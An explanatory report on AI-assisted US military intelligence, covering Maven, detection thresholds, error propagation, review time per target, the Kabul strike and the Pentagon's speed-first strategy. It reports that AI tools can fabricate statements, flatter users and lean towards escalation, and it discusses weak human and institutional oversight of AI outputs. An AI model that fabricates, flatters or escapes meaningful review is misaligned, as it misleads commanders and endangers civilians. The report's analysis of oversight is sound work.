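# Speed and error in AI-assisted military intelligence

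## How images and reports become operational decisions

Military intelligence turns raw information about an adversary, such as aerial photographs, intercepted messages and informants' accounts, into judgments that commanders can act on. Since 2017 the US armed forces have handed growing parts of this work to artificial intelligence. Computer vision software finds and labels objects in drone and satellite images and video. Large language models (LLMs) search, summarise and draft reports. The aim is to raise the tempo, the speed at which information leads to decisions and then action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the task in September 2026 as "making better decisions faster", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

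Speed also gives people less time to notice a mistake. In 2026, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and a false AI-written report about a Chinese ship drew public attention to that risk. Much of what the public knows about both comes from unnamed officials, and most of the evidence on the wider subject is American.

### From collection to decision

Information passes through seven steps before a strike: collection, processing, analysis, entry in a database or report, vetting, validation and decision. Armed forces divide the work in different ways, and in urgent cases staff combine several steps.

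In an invented example, a drone films a walled yard at the edge of a town in a country at war. A long truck with steel tubes on its bed is parked in the yard. The same evening, a listening station picks up a phone call in which one man tells another that "the pipes" will arrive before morning. Nobody on the intelligence side knows that the truck belongs to a firm that drills water wells, or that the pipes line the wells.

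During collection, a drone crew chooses where to point the camera and a technical team chooses which signals to record. The picture can already mislead, because dusk can flatten shapes, a steep angle can hide the drilling mast, and an error in the drone's position can put the yard a street away from its true location. The recording of the call may start mid-sentence, and the phone may have changed hands since someone linked its number to a name.

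Processing turns the recordings into a form analysts can use. Software fixes the video frames to a map, and a computer-vision model scans them. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a simple model of this kind, which takes in an image and returns one label from a list fixed in advance by its builders, such as jeep, truck, tank or "none of these". A drilling rig isn't on the list, so the model has to give it another label, and in the example it returns "missile launcher". Software, a linguist or both may transcribe and translate the phone call. Static, dialect or a word with two meanings can change the sense. Here the translation is correct, and so is the translator's added note that fighters in the region call rockets "pipes".

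An analyst then judges what the material means and compares it with whatever else the force knows about the place. Militaries combined sources this way before the current AI tools existed. Grossman and Goldman describe Real Time Regional Gateway, a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007. It merged intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground, and it cut the time for information to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Comparison protects against error only when the sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause. The analyst in the example sees the label "missile launcher" first and then takes "pipes" in the call to mean rockets. The call now seems to confirm the picture, but only because the picture shaped how the analyst interpreted it.

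The judgment is then recorded in a target database or a written report. The database is the official record of fixed sites the force might strike, and it lists each site's location, function and date of last review. Other findings go into reports. The yard is entered in the database as a missile storage site, and the evening's report includes one sentence about a rocket delivery. The analyst's doubt can be lost at this step, because "probably a launcher" does not fit well in a field meant for the site's function. The information's provenance (where it came from, when, and who handled it) can also be lost. The entry becomes outdated when the truck leaves the next day, because the database still lists the yard as a missile storage site.

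US practice then has two checks. Vetting, done mainly by intelligence staff, tests whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. The staff could order a new picture of the yard, or look through older ones and find the same truck at work on a farm. They could also pass the target because the picture and the call in the file agree. Validation, done by operations staff and military lawyers, tests whether striking a vetted target serves the operation and is lawful. These reviewers work largely from the description they receive, so if a well-driller's yard is described as a missile storage site, a lawyer can reason correctly and still approve the attack.

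The decision belongs to a commander with authority to order the strike, who may see very little of the material, perhaps only a line about the yard in a one-page brief. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report, cites an unnamed source who said officials frequently used AI to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

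### Detection, identification and lawful attack

Calling something a "target" can conflate three judgments. Detection is the judgment that a certain kind of object, such as a truck, is present. Identification is the judgment of what the object is and whose it is, such as an enemy missile launcher. The third is the legal judgment of whether the force may attack it.

Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Images don't show much of the information needed to make these judgments. The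 table sets out three versions of the scene in the yard.

| What is in the yard | What the software reports | Detection | Identification | May the force attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-drilling truck | Missile launcher | Right: a vehicle is there | Wrong | No, it is a civilian object |
| An enemy army ambulance at work | Enemy army truck | Right | Right on type and side, but incomplete | No, the law protects medical transport |
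| An enemy launcher beside a full clinic | Enemy missile launcher | Right | Right | Only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive |

Everything the software reported about the ambulance is true, but attacking it would still be unlawful. A better detector would report the same truck with more confidence. Buildings pose a similar problem, since a barracks that becomes a school may keep the same roof and walls. Accuracy figures for computer vision measure detection and sometimes identification, so a high score does not establish whether an attack would be lawful.

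Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds the US military's main targeting software, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets. He calls targeting a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That description fits the path above, in which people make the legal judgment and the decision, but it leaves open how much those people know beyond what the software has shown them.

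### Maven

The software is the Maven Smart System (Maven), which came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then took over the leading role. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field of activity, now use Maven. In September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

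Maven's basic function is to combine many data feeds on one map. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and cites officials who say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds radar and intercepted signals to the list. It also reports, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East.

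When a computer vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, Maven displays a yellow box around it on the user's screen. People review the labels, which CSIS calls "validating", but this is much narrower than validating a target. The analyst confirms that the label fits the picture and does not assess the purpose or lawfulness of a strike.

CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through the same feeds. Stanley has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. The software now puts these steps next to each other on one screen, and vetting and validation have to fit between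 them.

Palantir later added the language-model layer through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, set up automated assistants, and build small functions without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that LLMs can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built Maven tools that summarise State Department cables and the previous day's activity. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays this from an interview in the trade publication DefenseScoop. Terrill notes that the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application, so Maven produces written reports as well as taking them in.

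The models behind this layer changed in 2026. Until then Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first developer of leading models to put them on classified networks. It refused to drop contract terms barring mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

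There are conflicting accounts of when Claude was removed from Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said about 90 per cent of the wider migration was complete, with the rest due by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet several unnamed people, including former officials and contractors, told the BBC that the department was still using Claude, which was embedded in Maven, only days before 5 October, when the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The exact date remains uncertain, but both accounts are consistent with Claude having been gone from Maven since early October.

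On 11 October Sankar said the department now uses xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (which users can download and run themselves) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael had earlier mentioned OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for Maven. Anthropic cannot return as a supplier for now. A federal appeals court upheld its supply-chain designation on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but the designation still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

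Sankar said that users who build AI applications choose their own models. Two tools on the same system may therefore have different weaknesses, and evidence about Claude's errors in the early months of the Iran war does not apply to its successors. Outsiders may also have less official information. The Pentagon office that took over Maven in March has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts have urged it to publish more, as its predecessor did, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

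### False alarms and misses

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an item it flags that the user wasn't looking for, like the drilling truck. A miss is a real launcher it fails to flag. The two errors are linked because both depend on a threshold. Grossman and Goldman explain that models usually produce a score, and the surrounding system acts when the score crosses the threshold. In Maven's case, the action might be to draw a box.

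Suppose a model scores 10,000 vehicles from 0 to 1, and 100 of them are missile launchers. Launchers tend to score high and other vehicles low, but the ranges overlap. A launcher under a net may score 0.4 and a drilling truck 0.8. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
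| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 3,000 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also wrongly flags more trucks, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and only a better model or better images can separate them. In the middle row, the model wrongly flags only about 5 per cent of the harmless vehicles, yet 85 per cent of its flags are wrong because harmless vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1.

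The right detection threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A low threshold makes sense for a first search, since analysts can throw out the false alarms if they have time. A force that is about to fire needs far stronger evidence. Problems arise when people later in the process treat a box drawn at the search threshold as a finding. Misses are also harder to catch than false alarms, because they leave no box on the screen for anyone to question. If the software is searching for civilians near a target, a miss can make an occupied street look empty.

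Text search tools can return an irrelevant intercept or miss an important one. An LLM can also write a statement that appears in none of its sources. Grossman and Goldman point out that such errors are as grammatical and fluent as ordinary language, so readers can't spot them from the wording.

### How an early error travels

Each step relies on the output of the one before. The analyst starts from the label, the database entry records the analyst's judgment, and the lawyer works from the entry. LLMs can add steps. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which detections from an outside AI system go into Maven, where users can question an AI assistant about them in ordinary language. An assistant given only the detections has the words "missile launcher" and a position. However capable it is, it cannot detect the drilling mast, so its summary of launcher activity in the district will include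 the well-driller's truck.

Later checks remove an early error only if someone returns to the source. Suppose three people examine the original video without knowing what the others concluded, and each has an even chance of spotting the mistake. All three will miss it one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). If the second and third reviewers only confirm that the file agrees with the first reviewer's note, the error survives half the time, and the file still carries three approvals. The same problem arises if all three look at the same cropped frame with the same label, because whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the others.

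In the example, a reviewer going back to the source would watch the whole video instead of the single frame, or listen to the rest of the call, in which the two men might go on to discuss the depth of a well. Reviewers can do this only if the record still shows which video and which call the entry is based on.

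## The case for faster processing

Intelligence analysts have little time to go back to the original video. The Pentagon, Palantir and sympathetic analysts argue that software can save them time. They compare an initial review by software with the usual alternative, in which nobody looks at all. They also argue that making a decision when information is late or unread is an error too, though a less visible one.

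### More than people can look at

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to the think tank CSIS. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's imagery. At 250 working days a year, keeping up would take more than 21,000 analysts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the Pentagon, has a little over 15,000 specialists for all its work, its deputy director told Congress in March (Markham, 2026). The military's own drones and satellites collect far more imagery than Maxar's satellites do.

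The gap between the data collected and what people can process is growing. The NGA's director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in April that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The NRO, which runs US spy satellites, says it recently added more than 200 to its fleet and expects the growth to exceed what human operators can handle (NRO, 2026).

Analysts make errors when material goes unread, because the fact they are missing is often already in the archive. In the example of the well-driller's yard, older pictures showed the same truck at work on a farm. An analyst with ten minutes would probably not find them, but software that searches the archive for similar vehicles might.

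Another argument for software that gathers material faster is that it would leave analysts more time to examine the material carefully. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. He was speaking from memory, not citing a measurement, but the figures show how large the gain could be. In a ten-hour shift, 3 per cent is 18 minutes. If software halved the gathering time, the analyst would have more than five hours for analysis, about 17 times as much.

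Manual work can also introduce errors. When staff transferred findings between systems by hand, sometimes from printouts, they could miscopy a coordinate. One wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves a point by at least 110 metres, which in a town is enough to reach another building. Software that passes coordinates along unchanged removes that risk, but it also passes along any wrong labels.

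### What the output figures count

Supporters point to large gains in output, but some figures count the images, reports or detections that the software has processed, others count the sites that the software or its users have recommended for a strike, and others count the targets struck. A system could process a million images, recommend 500 targets and contribute to 50 strikes, and each number would fairly describe its output.

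The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The daily capacity figures come from Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She discusses Central Command's count of targets struck in Iran in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Two more figures come from the NGA itself, one in Markham's testimony and one in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.

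| Claim | Date | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts sorted 40% more imagery in a year | Undated, before November 2025 | NGA director, in Defense Daily | Items processed |
| Time to detect objects fell by up to 80% "in some cases" | March 2026 | Military commands, relayed by Markham | Search time |
| About 20 people matched a cell of some 2,000 | August 2024 | Probasco, from interviews and observation | Staff needed in an exercise |
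| Capacity rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day with LLMs | May 2026 | Manson, in GZERO Media | Targets the system can "process" |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran | 2026 | Central Command, in Tech Policy Press | Targets struck |

None of these is clearly a count of the targets the software recommended. Comparing that count with the number approved would show how often people reject its suggestions.

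The staffing claim compares 20 people with a cell of some 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She left out operational details because the system was in use, so outsiders can't tell what "matching" the Iraq cell meant or who judged it. The 20 people were also working in exercises that fired live rounds at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. The comparison also leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies who worked on the software. Even with generous allowances for all this, a hundredfold difference suggests a real saving in labour. The corps's leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting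 decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day is weaker evidence. The claim comes from an unnamed NGA official whom Manson interviewed for her book, and accounts differ on what it measures. GZERO Media refers to targets the system could process, CSIS reports a fivefold increase in "targeting speed", and Manson refers to targets the United States could hit. A force may be able to sort 5,000 candidates in a day without having the aircraft, the missiles or the reasons to attack them. One senior targeting officer gave a more modest estimate in 2024 of 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

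Central Command counted over 1,000 strikes in a day, but how much of that was due to AI is disputed. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says humans alone could not achieve that tempo. Manson, who has reported that the military used Maven in the campaign, is more cautious and says the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners who expect a war can list fixed sites months or years in advance, then strike many of them on the first night. A large opening salvo is therefore better evidence of a long list and a large supply of weapons than of fast analysis of new information. A better measure of that speed would be how quickly a force finds and strikes targets that were not on the list, but no published figures separate those strikes from the rest.

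### Delay as a source of error

The argument for speed is clearest for targets that move. Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher, and launchers of this type stay in one place for 30 minutes on average. A simple model is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of leaving in the next minute is the same however long the launcher has been parked. The probability that it is still there *t* minutes after the picture is e^(−t/30), where e is about 2.718.

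| Minutes since the picture | Probability that the launcher is still there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.14 |
| 120 | 0.02 |

A report that arrives after two hours may describe the picture perfectly, but in this model the launcher will have moved 98 times in 100. If the force fires, it hits empty ground or whoever has parked there since. A fresh picture just before firing would prevent that mistake, but the launcher would still have escaped. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes. After that long, the modeled probability that the launcher is still there is practically zero.

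The same model shows how long a second check can take before the delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. Suppose a quick look identifies launchers correctly 90 per cent of the time and a second check raises that to 99 per cent. The check improves the chance of being right by a tenth, but each minute of delay reduces the remaining chance that the launcher is there by about 3 per cent. The check therefore increases the expected number of launchers hit only if it takes less than about three minutes. This calculation leaves out the crew of a drilling truck who die when the quick look is wrong. Once their lives count, a longer check can be the better choice even though more launchers get away.

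Faster processing gains almost nothing when the target is a fixed building. A barracks will still be standing in two hours and probably in ten years, though by then it may have become a school. The age of the record matters far more. Suppose buildings change their use once every ten years on average. By the same formula, a five-year-old record has a 39 per cent chance of being out of date. Cutting the processing time from two hours to ten minutes lowers that figure by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

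Software can also help with old records if a force chooses to use it that way. Markham lists automated change detection, which compares new pictures of a place with earlier ones, among the tools that now do about 30 per cent of the NGA's basic analytic work. If run across a whole target database, such a tool could point staff to far more sites that have changed since the last review than people could find by hand. In RUSI's view, faulty historical data lay behind the Minab school strike, which suggests that this use deserves at least as much attention as faster strikes.

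### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Supporters of AI can also point out that people make terrible mistakes without its help. On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. US forces expected another attack, and their intelligence suggested it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later they found a white Corolla and followed it with drones for about eight hours.

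The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching saw him stop at a place they associated with Islamic State, where men loaded the car with containers. The watchers took these for explosives, but they were probably water containers. When Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said it had stopped an imminent attack and cited a second explosion as evidence that the car held a bomb. On 17 September, after journalists challenged that account, the head of Central Command admitted that the strike was a mistake and that the dead were civilians.

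Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and announced on 3 November that he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The team had linked the car to the threat early on and interpreted what it did afterwards in that light. The intelligence about a white Corolla may well have been sound, but the team was following the wrong one. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. Said judged that the child was easy to miss in real time, but that someone looking for civilians could find the child on a second viewing. He recommended steps to counter confirmation bias in the rooms where teams run strikes, better information sharing during missions, and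 a review of how teams check for civilians before firing.

A person detector might have put a box around the child, since its output doesn't depend on what the team expects to see. That is a fair argument for adding automated checks, though it applies to searching for civilians rather than targets. A detector set to find white Corollas would have flagged many cars in Kabul, and an early flag on Ahmadi's car could have strengthened the same mistaken belief.

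The strike is also an imperfect example of slow, human-only work. US forces were already using Maven during the airlift to display the situation on the ground, although in his public findings Said blamed human judgment and communication. The team watched the car for eight hours, but believed an attack could come at any moment. Said distinguished this kind of self-defence strike from a planned one, in which a force may study a person's movements for days. Kabul is good evidence that people can watch for hours and still be wrong, but weaker evidence that a faster process would have saved the family.

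### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth made a broader argument for speed in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January, a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defence Department. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how far a system does what its designers and users intend.

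In the memo, speed mostly means how fast the department adopts and updates its tools, which is different from tempo. Hegseth wanted suppliers to have their newest models in military use within 30 days of public release. He also asked for monthly reports on deployment speed and told the department to treat "test and evaluation and certification" rules that slow fielding as obstacles to remove. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, involves both kinds of speed, since it is meant to develop AI agents for every stage from campaign planning to the strike.

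Supporters argue that waiting puts a military at a disadvantage even when nothing visibly goes wrong, because its adversary is improving its own systems. They also argue that troops find a tool's weaknesses by using it, so the side that finds and fixes them fastest will end up with the more reliable tool. Accepting some errors early would then lead to fewer later. Probasco reports an example from the Scarlet Dragon programme, where soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it within a short time.

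That only works if somebody notices the errors. In an exercise, the organisers know where the practice targets are, so they soon discover a miss or a false alarm. In a war, there may be nobody who can check the results. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon took more than two weeks to accept that it had killed the wrong people. The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage, "mission impact" and model objectivity, but not error rates.

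A strategy that relies on learning from mistakes needs people whose job is to find them, and the Pentagon's monitoring appears patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The division that supports responsible use of AI across the department had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

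### Intelligence products with "no human hands"

The NGA has extended automation to finished reports. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was circulating intelligence that no person had touched, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each of these products has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The label also shows which part of the work the machine did, such as interpreting the image or sending out the result. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have this information so they could judge the risk and ask questions.

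By September 2025, Whitworth was saying that Maven would begin sending commanders wholly machine-generated intelligence, written with LLMs, in June 2026. He left in November 2025. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that the agency was finishing a plan to become an "AI first organization", with humans "in the loop on decisions that matter the most" (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). Neither she nor Markham gave Congress a count of fully automated products that spring, and it is unclear from the agency's public statements whether it met the June target.

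The case for speed is clear for routine work. If a commander wants to know every morning how many ships are in a port, an automatic count at six o'clock may be more useful than a checked one at noon, and an error of one or two ships will rarely matter. But Whitworth himself said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warnings of attack and the safety of navigation. The label also has to stay with the count, because if an analyst copies the count into a one-page brief without the border, the reader cannot tell that nobody checked it.

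### Output without error rates

Most of the figures in favour of speed come from organisations that use the software or sell it. The NGA presented its numbers to Congress while asking for money for more AI. Probasco relied heavily on people who had built or used Maven. CSIS drew partly on unpublished documents from Palantir. It writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it bases that claim on features of the software, such as human review of labels, and not on a test of the results. These sources know the system better than anyone else and may well be right about how much faster it is, but they also have reasons to publish their successes first.

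A system that processes more targets also makes more mistakes unless its error rate falls in proportion. If 5 per cent of the targets it processes are wrong, later checks have 50 mistakes to catch at 1,000 targets a day and 250 at 5,000. To keep the number at 50, the error rate would have to fall to 1 per cent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But none of the public output figures includes an error rate, so they cannot show whether the number of mistakes has gone up or down.

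## The case that checking falls behind

A military that wants software to scan twice as many images can buy more computing power. If it wants twice as many people who can tell a drilling truck from a missile launcher, it has to recruit and train them, which takes much longer. Critics of the Pentagon's approach argue that because human review can't grow as quickly as machine output, a faster system leaves less scrutiny for each item, even when a person approves every one.

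Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that AI-enabled systems overload people by producing more data than they can process. Supporters say the software relieves analysts of footage they could never watch. Both can be right about different stages of the work. A detector that reduces a thousand hours of video to 300 detections saves a great deal of watching, but someone still has to judge each detection.

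### Errors that get through

A short formula captures the argument:

errors that get through = items × share of items that are wrong × share of wrong items that review misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software proposes 100 items a day, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones. One of the five mistakes gets through. If the software proposes 1,000 items a day and both rates stay the same, 50 are wrong and ten get through. To let only one through, the reviewers would have to catch 49 of the 50, or 98 per cent.

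Reviewers have less time to check each item as the number of items grows. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have a total of 14,400 minutes. That is 14.4 minutes per item if there are 1,000 items, and about 2.9 minutes if there are 5,000.

| Items a day | Wrong items | Errors that get through if review catches 80% | Catch rate that lets only one through | Review time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
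| 100 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 144 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 98% | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 99.6% | 2.9 minutes |

In every row, one item in a hundred is an error that got through. If a force struck the same 5,000 targets in a day instead of a month, it would make the same 50 mistakes, as long as reviewers caught the same share of errors. Besides the growth in output, critics therefore need to show either that faster processing leads a force to attack more targets or that reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes when they have less time.

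### Less time for each item

Militaries are bringing AI into the choice of targets and weapons and into judgments about civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks. A reviewer with 2.9 minutes per item who wants to check what the object is, whether the record is current and who lives nearby has less than a minute for each question. That is too little time to watch a five-minute clip of the original video, so the reviewer has to rely on the label and summary in the file. Having a second person check every item would cut the time for each check to 1.4 minutes.

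How much this matters depends on how quickly people find mistakes. A simple assumption is that each extra minute of scrutiny catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If reviewers catch 80 per cent in 14.4 minutes, the share they miss after *t* minutes is 0.2^(t/14.4). After 2.9 minutes they have caught only about 28 per cent, so about 181 of the 250 wrong items in a day of 5,000 get through, instead of the 50 that would get through if they still caught 80 per cent. That is about eighteen times as many as on the day with 1,000 items, for five times the output.

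Real reviewers may not follow that curve. They can spot some mistakes in ten seconds but would miss others even after an hour, because nothing in the file reveals them. If most mistakes are of those two kinds, extra review time makes little difference. Testing this requires experiments on reviewers under time pressure, and the critics' case depends heavily on the results.

Review can also weaken because fewer people see an item. Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press that much of Drew Cukor's struggle as head of Project Maven was to go around the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. He wanted to get better intelligence to the people who needed it. Cutting out a handover saves time, but intelligence staff do most of the vetting. Suppose 50 of a day's 1,000 items are wrong, and an intelligence officer and an operations officer each catch 80 per cent of mistakes, independently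 of each other. If both check every item, they miss two of the 50 mistakes. If only one checks, that officer misses ten.

### What an approval proves

Pentagon leaders often respond to worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person decides. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Critics can accept this and still object that a person can approve a target without examining the evidence, so approval alone does not prove that the person was in control.

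The law does not specify how much checking is enough. Lyngaas writes that it makes commanders responsible for strikes but sets no explicit limits on where a force can use AI in the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Legal experts told him that the speed of AI tools raises new questions about when and how often a human needs to be involved.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Manson says the US military knows that AI can be biased, make things up, flatter its users and lean towards escalation, but does not yet have adequate fixes for any of these problems.

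This is one man's experience, and it doesn't show that any target he accepted was wrong. His growing trust may have been reasonable if the software had a good record, but he had no way to recognise the cases where it was wrong. Someone who doesn't know why the machine flagged a vehicle can compare the box with the picture, but can't tell whether the machine relied on the steel tubes, the location or an old database entry.

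Witnesses took up the same problem in Washington on 16 September 2026. They told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing was organised around wider questions of law and accountability, and its notice warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses:

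- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

The Pentagon and its suppliers had no witness on the panel, so the hearing is better evidence of what the critics think than of how US staff review targets. The record also includes a 2024 article on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) by Amnesty International and other groups. The statement calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain, which goes much further than asking for better review.

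A log of approvals can't settle the dispute, because careful and hurried approvals look the same in it. Rejections are a little more informative. With the invented figures above, careful reviewers would reject about 40 of 1,000 items as wrong. If the reviewers rejected none, the software might be nearly perfect or they might have stopped looking. To find out which, someone would have to check a sample of approved items against the sources, or add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

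Public figures from the Iran war are too imprecise for even the simpler test. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), an article on the website War on the Rocks, says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command reported striking more than 1,000 targets. If both figures are right and cover the same sites, people turned down very few of the suggestions. It is at least as likely that writers have used one number for both targets suggested and targets struck.

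Hehir reports that when critics pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths from strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI, it replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. Without a record of when AI was used, nobody can work out how often reviewers miss its mistakes.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons beyond the moment of firing to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Some lawmakers are concerned about AI that generates target lists or operational plans, which a person may well approve before anyone attacks.

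### Less testing for each model

People who test models before deployment are under the same pressure as people who review targets. The January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring, except those set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry, who support wider military use of AI, think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they argue that the Pentagon did not build enough to replace them.

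The old approach to testing suited software that did one task and stayed the same, so the results of one round could stay valid for years. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not expand its testing facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match. If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models a year to examine, or about one every 11 days. The January strategy sets a goal of having the newest models in use within 30 days of release.

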